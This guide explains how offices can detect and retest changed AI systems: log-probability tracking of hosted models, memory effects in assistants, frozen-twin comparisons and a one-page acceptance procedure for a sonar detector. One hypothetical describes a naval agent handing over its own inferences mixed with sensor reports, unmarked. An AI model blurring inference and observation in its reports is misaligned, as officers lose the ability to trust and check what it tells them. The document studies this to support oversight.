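Users can check for some model changes themselves. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely next words or word fragments. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent each service the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first fragment of the reply. Because these probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, the researchers compare averages from two periods, then shuffle the replies between the periods to test whether chance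 could explain the difference. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of retraining. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

One study monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 of them. The rate was 2.2 changes per model per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. If changes came at random at those rates, a model that an office accepted a month ago would have a 17% chance of having changed since then if Fireworks hosted it, and a 6% chance if Chutes did.

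The check detects changes that may be harmless, and new hardware can trigger it as well as a new model. It also works only where the service reports probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that this was true of 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It finds prompts for which tiny changes to a model greatly alter how often each reply appears, then tracks those frequencies. When either method detects a change, the office should rerun its hidden test questions.

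### Agents that change themselves

Some systems change without an update from their supplier. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan steps, use tools and keep notes from one session to the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that maintains a picture of ships and submarines for a naval task group. When the watch changes, the agent hands over its own inferences together with the sensor reports, without marking which is which, so the relieving officer can't tell how much of the picture comes from observation. The version number hasn't changed since the system was tested, so nothing prompts another test.

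The researchers reviewed 26 documents on testing military AI, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices, all of which are less likely to hold for AI agents.

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent invents new sequences of actions as it works |
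| They know the inputs beforehand | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | The set can grow after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over between runs |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Memory alters behaviour under an unchanged version number |
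| The goal stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts behave the same way once assembled | Agents send each other free text that no specification covers |
| A human can supervise | The operator may lack the time or understanding to step in |

Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from the properties of agents, without testing any systems. Classified programmes may already have answers to some of them. The review also leaves out conventional machine learning, which includes the sonar detector. Still, results for the detector can go out of date in much the same way when the mines change, even without an update to the model's weights.

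One possible remedy is a frozen twin, a copy of the agent as it was when it passed its test. Testers periodically give the twin a sample of live inputs and compare its behaviour with that of the agent in service. A difference may be harmless, since an agent that has learned where the supply ships are should behave differently from one that hasn't. But because the twin stays fixed, the comparison can reveal a slow decline that a monitor might miss if it kept recalculating what is normal.

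When testers can't produce the evidence, Richard and colleagues propose managing the remaining uncertainty through "defined expiry conditions and assigned ownership". Test results would lapse under stated conditions, and a named person would be responsible for what happens then. Richard and colleagues don't specify how much change in behaviour should lead to a retest or a rollback.

### After last month's acceptance

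An office's decision to accept an assistant applies to the memory, tools and settings the assistant had at the time, and to the work it was doing then. If the assistant keeps a memory, the office can check whether that memory affects its answers by asking the same 50 hidden questions in an account that staff have used all month and in a new one. Suppose the assistant gets 45 right in the new account and 39 in the used one, with seven questions right only in the new account and one only in the used account. If memory made no difference, the chance of a split at least that lopsided in the new account's favor would be 9/256, or about 0.035. The office would have good reason to clear the memory and ask the questions again.

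The sonar unit can write its expiry conditions on the same page as its other criteria. Acceptance might lapse after three months, when the unit enters new waters, when a new type of mine is reported, or when anything between the sonar and the screen changes. Three months is a guess, and the unit should shorten it if retests keep finding problems. Kapusta and colleagues also call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears, but they let each organisation set the intervals.

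The owner should be one named officer, who hands over the duty when leaving the post. The page must also state what happens on expiry, because there may be no safer version to return to. A reasonable default is to treat the detector as untested, so that crews resume the second sonar search until someone reruns the test.

### The procedure on one page

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) envisages a similar division of labour. Its 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, give the aim of helping working testers without AI expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution" with guides and ready-made tools. The slides don't report whether any testers have reached it. They also warn that a team will almost certainly split its data between training and testing wrongly the first time, so it should save some for later.

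With each version, the developer supplies:

1. A version number that covers the weights, the settings and the surrounding software.
2. A list of what has changed, which data went into the retraining, and where the developer expects trouble.
3. Its own test results, with counts of negative and positive flips.
4. A working copy of the previous version.

A test professional prepares these once, and revises them when the waters or the task change:

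5. Hidden cases with known answers, and reserves for every combination of conditions.
6. The test design and cards, including the groups to compare, such as the four seabeds.
7. A page of criteria for the commander to sign, with the margin, the floor, the must-pass cases, the expiry conditions and the owner's name.
8. A program that counts flips and applies the criteria, and planted errors that measure how well the operators judge.

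At each update, the operators:

9. Check that the version under test is the one the drones will run.
10. Replay the hidden cases through both versions, following the cards.
11. Judge the stored pictures on which the versions disagree, without knowing which version gave which answer.
12. Use the new version as they would in ordinary work, and report anything odd.
13. Run the program and sign the finding before they speak to the developer.
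14. Rehearse the rollback, then release an accepted version to one drone first.

The decision goes up to the commander, with advice from the test professional, if:

- the new version fails a criterion but somebody wants to use it anyway
- the result is inconclusive, or the losses cluster in a group that nobody named beforehand
- an operator has made a complaint that nobody can explain
- a new threat has made the old version dangerous to keep
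- the rollback failed in rehearsal
- the acceptance has expired and there is no time to retest.
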